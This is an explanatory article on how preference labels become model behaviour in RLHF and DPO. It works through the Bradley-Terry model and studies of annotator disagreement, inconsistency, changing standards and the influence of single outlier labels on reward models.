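# How annotator disagreement and outlier preferences shape what models learn from preference data

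## How does a preference label become a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This gives it broad knowledge, but a model that predicts text well can still answer questions badly, so developers train it further. In one part of this training, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then adjust the model to make responses of the preferred kind more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems.

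Some annotators are paid to compare responses, while others are chatbot users who click on one of two answers. The label for each comparison records which response the annotator thought was better. Annotators often disagree, and some labels, called outliers, are far from what the other labels would predict. An outlier may be a mistake, an honest view that few people share, or an attempt to steer the model. Its effect depends on how training turns labels into behaviour.

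Preferences matter most where nothing else can settle which response is better. A computer can check a sum or test code, but no such check can rank two poems. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI model, where neither is the correct answer. Developers also use AI systems as judges, and Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

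### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a user writes, "I have some savings and a student loan at 3 per cent. Should I pay off the loan or invest?" Response A is two sentences long and recommends paying off the loan. Response B compares the interest on the loan with what the savings might earn elsewhere, and leans towards investing. An annotator chooses B.

Each comparison becomes a row of data containing the prompt, the response labelled better and the response labelled worse. The row leaves out much of what the annotator thought. Some labelling screens ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert explains that developers still reduce the answer to a binary signal when they train the reward model. A weak preference and a strong one then produce the same row. The label also doesn't show whether the preferred response is good, since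 both could be bad advice.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the pipeline OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Annotators first wrote example answers, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. Annotators then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one person's view of one prompt can fill many rows of the dataset. These comparisons were so closely related that shuffling them into the dataset made the reward model overfit, so the developers kept all the comparisons from a prompt together in training and averaged over them.

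### From comparisons to scores

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. Nobody tells it what the score of B should be. The developers have only comparisons, and they need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depend on the difference between their scores:

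$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of 50 per cent that an annotator picks B, and if B scores 0.85 higher than A, it gives about 70 per cent.

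Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. For one comparison the penalty, or loss, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

The quantity in brackets is the margin, which is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the one labelled worse. If B scores 0.85 higher than A, a label favouring B gives a loss of 0.36 and a label favouring A gives a loss of 1.20. The developers average this loss over all comparisons and adjust the network's parameters to reduce it.

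If ten annotators judge the pair and seven choose B, the loss on that pair is lowest when B's score is higher by log(7/3), or about 0.85. The score difference is thus the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other, and a 70-30 split produces a modest gap. If the pair has only one label, a vote for B is unanimous, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens. Only the other comparisons and the limits of training keep the gap from growing indefinitely. Because the same network scores every prompt, the label on the loan question also shifts the scores of responses its annotator never saw.

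### From scores to behaviour

The language model under training is the policy. For any prompt $x$ it gives each possible response $y$ a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The developers want responses with high scores, but they also want the policy to stay close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that came out of imitating the example answers. They therefore maximise

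$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

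*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that strays from them may produce poor responses that still score highly. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

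To derive the best policy, we divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. We then move the score inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The products no longer add up to one, so we divide them by their sum, $Z(x)$. The objective is now the KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted reference, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is the reweighted reference.

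In the loan example, suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often. Training multiplies the odds of B against A by $\exp(0.85/\beta)$, where 0.85 is the gap between their rewards. With $\beta = 1$ the odds become 7 to 3, matching the annotators' split. With $\beta = 0.5$ they are about 5.4 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 4,800 to 1 (7/3 raised to the tenth power). At that last setting, the trained model almost never produces A, even though three annotators in ten would have chosen it.

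In practice, developers approximate this solution with reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. This stage needs no annotators. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the preference labels influenced the policy only through the reward model's scores.

### Training on the comparison directly

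Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same row of data and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution and run it backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores follow from the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Writing $y_w$ for the response labelled better and $y_l$ for the one labelled worse, the loss for one comparison becomes

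$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but the score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives each response an equal chance of being preferred. Training on a label favouring B then raises the probability of B relative to A, with a stronger push when the current scores favour A.

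The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out that this can happen while both probabilities drop, if the rejected response drops further. The lost probability then goes to responses that no annotator compared. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas in the reinforcement-learning route the policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them.

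DPO and training with a separate reward model handle disagreement in mostly the same way, because both fit scores to comparisons by the Bradley-Terry rule. DPO stores those scores in the policy itself, so nobody can inspect them in a separate model before training the policy.

### The shared ranking underneath

Both routes assume, as Rafailov and colleagues state, that some hidden reward function generates the annotators' preferences. That function takes a prompt and a response as inputs, but not the identity of the annotator. Under this assumption, all annotators share one ranking of responses, and each label is a noisy reading of it.

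In this model, the noise in the votes depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so everyone's votes are mixed on close pairs and nearly unanimous on clear ones. Majority preferences must also follow a single ranking. If B beats A by 7 to 3 and C beats B by 7 to 3, the score differences add up, and C must beat A by about 5.4 to 1. The model therefore cannot represent a population in which most people prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.

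The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement. With a 70-30 split in favour of B, it predicts that three labels in ten will favour A, but it doesn't capture any pattern in who disagrees. In one group of annotators, each person might waver and choose A three times out of ten. In another, three people in ten might always choose A and the other seven always choose B. If each person is asked once, both groups give the same count on average, and so the same score difference. That difference doesn't describe anyone in the second group, where seven people in ten think B is clearly better and three think it is clearly worse.

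Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well, but he is much more critical of the theory behind it. Economists justify reducing a person's preferences to one number with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires those preferences to be complete and consistent in several ways. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on context and framing, are sometimes circular, and mix many qualities such as honesty, tone and length. His praise and criticism are compatible because a score can predict most votes, and training on it can improve the average response, even when it misdescribes the voters' preferences.

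The assumption would be easier to check if several people judged each pair, but often only one does. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most of their comparisons, to save money, and noted that repeated labels could have revealed where contractors disagreed. A single label for A on the loan question cannot show how many annotators would agree with it. That label would turn up 95 per cent of the time if 95 per cent of annotators favoured A, but also 30 per cent of the time if 70 per cent favoured B.

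Other rows help a little. A reward model fitted to thousands of financial questions might give A only a 10 per cent chance, which would make the label look surprising. But that estimate also comes from single labels, and it assumes the loan question is like the others. The label could be unexpected because the annotator is unusual or because the question is. A dataset with one label per pair has no second annotator's answer to test whether the label was typical, and no repeat answer from the same annotator, some days later, to test whether it was stable.

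### Why the same outlier can need opposite treatment

Suppose most annotators would choose B by a wide margin, but the label in the dataset favours A. This mismatch could have several causes.

The annotator may have misread the interest rate as 13 per cent, which would make paying off the loan plainly the better advice, or she may have meant to click on B. She would change the label if someone pointed out the mistake.

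Another annotator may have understood both responses and chosen A because he believes, for religious reasons, that people should pay off interest-bearing debt before doing anything else with their money. He could explain his choice and would make the same one next week. This is a minority preference, meaning a considered judgement that few other annotators share.

A strategic label is meant to change the model's behaviour rather than to report which response the annotator thinks is better. For example, an annotator who campaigns against share-dealing by small savers may think B is the better answer to this user's question but still mark it as worse, along with every other response that mentions investing, because she wants the finished model to stop recommending it.

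Finally, the annotator may have no settled view. He finds the responses hard to separate and chooses A, but would choose B tomorrow. His answer is unstable rather than a fourth kind of outlier, since it can just as easily match the majority's. Lambert points out that this can happen when people label many examples in a row, because their preferences shift as they go, and that training still treats the labels as independent.

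All of these people leave the same row in the dataset, but a developer should respond to each differently. Errors should be corrected or deleted, and if they are rare and don't lean in one direction, collecting more labels will outweigh them. More labels will also outweigh the religious annotator's, which removes information about what some users want. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give that group's labels more weight.

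Giving rare views extra weight would help the campaigner. Her labels all favour the same side, so they don't cancel out as random errors do, and if she recruits others, the number of such labels can grow with the dataset. To limit her influence, a developer needs to cap how much one person or coordinated group can contribute, or combine labels in a way that gives no advantage to misreporting. When an annotator's answer is unstable, it is enough to ask again and record a near-tie, because the harm comes from training on a random choice as if it were a firm preference.

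The categories also overlap. An annotator may think carefully and still choose response A because a fluent but false claim persuaded her, which makes her judgement both considered and mistaken. The religious annotator might exaggerate by marking down good responses, hoping to offset a majority he expects to lose to. Telling such cases apart requires information that isn't in the row, such as the annotator's reasons, answers to a repeated question, or the same person's record across many prompts. A developer who has only the rows must apply one policy to all of them. Deleting surprising labels would remove the religious annotator's sincere preferences as well as misclicks, but keeping every label would include those exaggerated to offset the majority.

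## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

In two public datasets where several people judged the same pairs of responses, annotators disagreed on 39 and 24 per cent of pairs. Many of these disagreements seem to come from differences in taste or from vague prompts, and some come from mistakes. People also sometimes contradict their own earlier answers when asked the same question again.

### Measuring agreement

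Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each with a long response and a short one, and agree on 70. They would agree on about 50 pairs by chance if each picked the long response half the time, and on about 68 if each picked it 80% of the time. In the second case, both would pick the long response on 64 pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and the short one on 4 (0.2 × 0.2).

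Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator picks each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators who pick the long response half the time have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.40. Those who pick it 80 times in 100 have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.06. They both prefer long responses, but beyond that, one annotator's choices barely predict the other's.

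When annotators also record how strong a preference is, plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, so researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa. Its penalty for a mismatch grows with the square of the distance between the two answers. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", neighbouring answers get a penalty of 1 and opposite ends get a penalty of 16. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

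Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gave an early figure for raw agreement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared their own choices with their crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found agreement of about 63 per cent, which they called poor compared with similar projects, including OpenAI's InstructGPT. If both groups picked each side equally often, 63 per cent corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

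The company had let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and had selected them for how well they wrote, not how often they agreed with anyone else. Some of their choices were plainly mistaken, since they often preferred responses with broken web links. The reward model also predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately on the 320 pairs than on the full test set, so these pairs may have been unusually hard.

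### How often annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that have several annotators per pair of responses and take most of their prompts from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who chose the better response or a tie and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored every response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers derived preferences from these scores, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

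The researchers called a pair "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which response was better. They left out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the average penalty for disagreement was 73 per cent of what chance would produce in MultiPref and 61 per cent in HelpSteer2.

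The HelpSteer2 figure covers all the annotations. The original public release left out pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who trained on it would have seen more consensus than the annotators had.

HelpSteer2 had fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref but more sharp conflicts. Different annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 15 per cent of HelpSteer2's pairs, compared with 11 per cent of MultiPref's. The difference in method could explain part of this, because annotators who score responses separately can give both the same score without deciding which is better.

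We can't tell from these rates why people disagreed. Four annotators who agreed completely, but who each independently misclicked on one label in ten, would still split on 34 per cent of pairs. The figure would be 27 per cent with three annotators and 41 per cent with five. A rate near 39 per cent could therefore come from frequent differences of taste or from occasional carelessness, and someone has to read the responses to tell which.

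### Taste, vague prompts and mistakes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed. Their percentages add up to more than 100 because the disagreement over one pair can have several causes.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
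|---|---|---|---|
| Vague task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to expect of the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to object to a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to claim the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
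| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline or push back | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Earlier research found that annotators favour long responses on average, but the split votes show that individuals often want different amounts of detail.

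Annotators who share the same standards can still disagree when a prompt is vague. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software), one response was an in-character introduction and the other was a command prompt. Both are reasonable ways to follow the instruction, so annotators have to guess which one the user meant.

Disagreement over safety and kinds of refusal was fairly common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The causes of disagreement therefore depend on which prompts a developer collects. If a dataset has few sensitive questions, its annotators will appear to agree about safety more than they do.

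Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influence more than 75 per cent of them. They also found that standard reward models often predict a clear winner on pairs where annotators disagree, which matters if most disagreements do reflect preferences.

But the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators for their reasons. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so an annotator who misclicked can easily look like one who prefers short answers. If the responses also differ in tone, a disagreement may seem to be about tone when one annotator missed a factual error that another noticed. The coders' agreement with each other was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Their work is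 good evidence that most disputed pairs contain something sensible people could disagree about, but weaker evidence that this caused the annotators to disagree.

### Does one person give the same answer twice?

In these datasets, each person judged each pair only once, so a three-to-one split could come from one person who firmly disagrees or from people who might answer differently if asked again.

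The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in 1964. He reported that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no settled opinion and to be answering because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference while being questioned, so describing the same outcome as "90 per cent survival" or "10 per cent mortality" leads to different choices.

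Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same behaviour in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful it would be to help with a prompt. Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so the researchers searched for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing more than once. They used software to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and measure how similar the lists were. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

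By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The median inconsistency rate across annotators was 56 per cent in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few careless people.

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. A median of 56 per cent doesn't fit easily with an overall rate of 20 per cent, and an appendix to the same paper gives a rate of 55 per cent at the same threshold, from about 44,000 pairs, without explaining the difference. The search also matched prompts but not responses, so it counted some pairs as inconsistent when the scores were for different responses. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

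The better evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The two scores in each case differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, such as scores of 47 and 1 on separate occasions for a response that merely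 repeated the user's words. The researchers interpreted the last case, a political statement scored 63 and 85, as reflecting a real but unsettled opinion.

These 44 cases show that a score can vary widely even when the text is the same. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had decided in advance that nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference about such messages. They acknowledge that others might classify the borderline cases differently, and that they cannot observe what an annotator was thinking.

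The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. A single researcher judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of the children at risk, so the overall rate of 36 per cent includes some justified differences in scores.

On the three equivalent pairs, 71 per cent of annotators' scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

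The averages for these pairs show two kinds of instability. The reactor requests averaged about 80 with one wording and 65 with the other, so the wording moved scores in a common direction. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 per cent of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were only about one point apart because the individual changes cancelled out, as random errors do. Adding a hundred annotators would not remove the shift in the reactor case, because the same wording would move their scores in the same direction.

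Two annotators can each give the same answers every time and still disagree with each other because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Rewriting the instructions would make more sense here than treating the disagreement as a clash of values.

PluriHarms found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural information explained little or none of the variation in how consistent annotators were. Developers therefore can't avoid inconsistency by choosing a particular kind of person. Removing inconsistent annotators afterwards can change the majority's verdict on a prompt.

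Both datasets contain scores, whereas most preference training uses comparisons. Choosing between two responses can be easier than deciding whether one deserves a 50 or a 70, so comparisons may be more stable than these scores. To find out, developers would need to show annotators some pairs a second time, but a small subset would be enough.

### When both responses are acceptable

An annotator who has to choose the better of two responses cannot report that both are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much information this loses by asking 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses one at a time. The study used 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three responses from different AI models. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not.

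For 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the most popular response to these prompts would discard another that most participants accepted. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed the present federation.

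The 79 per cent figure depends mostly on how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 625 of the 963 they judged, or 65 per cent. If each vote had independently had a 65 per cent chance of approval, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had at least two responses approved by a majority, so the figure is not evidence that participants agreed on particular responses. These participants did usually find more than one response good enough, in 70 per cent of their individual judgements.

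The same judgements would look different as forced choices. If three annotators find both responses in a pair equally acceptable and each picks one at random, they will split two to one on three-quarters of such pairs and appear unanimous on the rest. A dataset of forced choices can therefore contain both disagreement and consensus that come from the form of the question.

Chua and colleagues argue that a format in which every comparison has a winner may create a false consensus, producing the shared preference that training assumes. The choice of winner can be arbitrary. In their data, two or more responses tied for the most approvals on 44 of the 107 prompts, so the winner depended on a tie-breaking rule.

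Their format also doesn't record when a person accepts two responses but clearly prefers one, which a developer needs to know to improve a model. A screen could record the preference and whether each response is acceptable separately. Bai and colleagues handled near-ties more simply, by leaving out comparisons where the crowdworker had chosen the weakest available preference.

There were too few participants to represent Malaysia, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They assigned prompts at random, so some participants may have judged questions about regions or communities they don't belong to.

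### Experts, the public and AI judges

Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared trained in-house experts with annotators hired from the general public on 209 pairs of responses, in subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics. Each group marked one response in each pair as better or called the two equal. The groups gave the same answer 70 per cent of the time and chose opposite winners only 4.5 per cent of the time. In about a quarter of cases, one group preferred a response and the other called the two equal.

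The researchers also used GPT-4 (then a leading AI model) as a judge on 85 pairs, focusing on cases where the experts and the public had disagreed. It agreed with the experts on 64 per cent and with the public annotators on 44 per cent. These pairs are harder than the original 209, so the 64 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 70 per cent, although Yan and colleagues present the fall as a sign that AI judges match experts less well than people do.

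On these disputed pairs, the AI judge agreed with the experts more often than with the public. Agreement rates cannot show whether it chose the better answers or favoured the same style as the experts. If it favoured the same style, a developer who replaced public annotators with this judge would reduce measured disagreement by leaving out the public's preferences.

### Standards that change over time

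People's standards can also change in the same direction. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. Voters can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both responses are bad. The study kept only votes on models with fixed versions, about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

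For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17 per cent over the whole period. The share rose in each of 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The researchers explain this by proposing that voters reject both responses when even the better one falls below their personal threshold, which rises as they get used to better models. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024, even though the models had improved greatly.

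A change in who visited the site doesn't seem to explain the trend. Individual voters who were active for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. However, the researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" could be several people sharing a connection.

The prompts also changed from vote to vote, and harder questions could make the same models look worse. The public data don't include the text of the prompts. When the researchers adjusted for language, subject matter and difficulty, the trend barely fell, to 1.63 points a month. This makes changes in the prompts a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

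Choices between responses were much steadier. Most of the votes came from 2024, and during that year the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, but that year had few votes, and they covered a small set of early models.

The age of a label therefore matters more to a developer when the label records whether a response is acceptable than when it records which of two responses is better. Chen and colleagues corrected for the drift by estimating each month's change from votes on other models and subtracting it, which reduced the average model's trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could make a similar correction by regularly showing annotators the same pairs of responses.

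## How far can one unusual label move a reward model?

One more label hardly changes the fitted scores when annotators split evenly on a pair of responses, but a single dissenting label can shift them more than ten times as far when nearly everyone else agrees. That shift can carry over to pairs that nobody compared. A label also has more effect when few others cover similar responses.

### How hard one comparison pulls

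Training lowers the loss −log σ(m), where m is the margin. To find how hard one comparison pulls on the scores, we differentiate this loss. The derivative of log σ(m) is σ′(m)/σ(m), and σ′(m) equals σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -(1-\sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m)$$

The minus sign means that training pushes the margin up. The size of the push, σ(−m), is the comparison's weight, and it equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. A label has a weight of 0.01 if the model gave the annotator's choice a 99 per cent chance, and 0.99 if the model gave it a 1 per cent chance.

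In the loan example, seven in ten annotators chose B, and the fitted score for B was 0.85 higher than the score for A. At that gap, each label for B widens the gap with a weight of 0.30, and each label for A narrows it with a weight of 0.70. Seven times 0.30 and three times 0.70 both equal 2.1, so the gap stays the same. At a gap of 4.6, the weights are about 0.01 for B and 0.99 for A, so one label for A offsets 99 labels for B.

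The same weight appears in the DPO gradient derived by Rafailov and colleagues, except that β multiplies the whole expression. Every margin is zero when DPO training starts, so every comparison has a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. At that stage, a misclick counts as much as a typical label. As the policy learns the majority's preferences, typical labels lose weight and the misclick gains it.

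The most surprising labels get a weight close to 1. This is useful when the model is confidently wrong and the label corrects it, but harmful when the label is the mistake. The weight can't exceed 1, which limits the pull of any one comparison. Under a redescending objective, the weight would fall back towards zero for the most surprising labels.

### One label among a hundred

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair, and the reward model can set the pair's score gap to fit their votes exactly. The table shows what happens when one annotator's vote switches from B to A.

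| Votes for B and A | Fitted gap | Gap after one switch | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 70:30 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 90:10 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 0.11 |
| 99:1 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 |

In every row, the switch removes a push of σ(−m) in one direction and adds a push of σ(m) in the other, so the total push changes by σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. The rows differ in how strongly the other labels counter this change. As the gap moves, their weights change and push it back at a rate of Np(1 − p), where N is the number of labels and p is the share that favour B. With 100 labels, this rate is 25 for an even split and 0.99 for a 99:1 split.

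Dividing 1 by 25 gives the shift of 0.04 in the first row. Dividing 1 by 0.99 gives about 1, more than the true shift of 0.70, because the resistance grows as the gap narrows. Researchers search for outlying labels with influence functions, which also divide a label's pull by the resistance of the other labels.

In each row, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses B falls by one percentage point. The difference between 99 and 98 per cent hardly matters for this pair alone, but the reward model assigns scores, and the logistic function is so flat near 0 and 1 that a small change in probability there requires a large change in score.

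If all 100 annotators choose B, the fitted gap has no finite value, because widening it always lowers the loss, just as it does with a single label. Developers can limit the gap by penalising large scores, a form of regularisation, or by stopping training early. Bai and colleagues typically made only one pass through their comparisons, which also limits how far the scores can move.

For example, with a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the gap, 100 unanimous labels give a gap of about 5.2. A penalty ten times weaker gives about 7.2, so the size of the gap partly depends on the developer's settings. A single dissenting label makes the gap finite even without a penalty, at 4.6. With the original penalty, the first dissenting label lowers the gap from 5.2 to 4.2.

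Whether a sample includes that dissenter is largely luck. If 99 per cent of potential annotators prefer B, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of being unanimous, a 37 per cent chance of containing one dissenter, and a 26 per cent chance of containing two or more. Samples from the same population can therefore produce very different gaps.

Misclicks also distort lopsided pairs the most. Suppose annotators click the wrong response 2 per cent of the time. Even with unlimited data, the fitted reward gap falls only from 0.85 to 0.81 on a pair where 70 per cent of people prefer B, but from 6.9 to 3.8 where 99.9 per cent do.

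Simulations can miss this problem if they assume that people make fewer mistakes on clear cases, because accidental clicks may not follow that pattern. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes this assumption, drawing on psychological models in which people confuse similar options more often. At its default setting, the chance of a correct label is the logistic function of the true reward gap between the two responses, so an annotator mislabels a pair with a gap of 4.6 about one time in 100.

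A reward model can tolerate a lot of noise when the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from that model differed from the noiseless answer in 33.6 per cent of 300,000 cases. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage done by a particular label, which depends more on how lopsided the preference is and how many other labels bear on the same pair.

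### Pairs that nobody labelled

A dataset covers only a small share of the comparisons that a reward model will have to make. For the rest, the model relies on scores it learned from other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse how a small change in one preference affects another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring option i to option j follows from how each compares with a third option, k:

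$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p_{ik})(1-p_{kj})}{p_{ik}\,p_{kj}}}$$

Equivalently, the odds of i against j are the odds of i against k times the odds of k against j.

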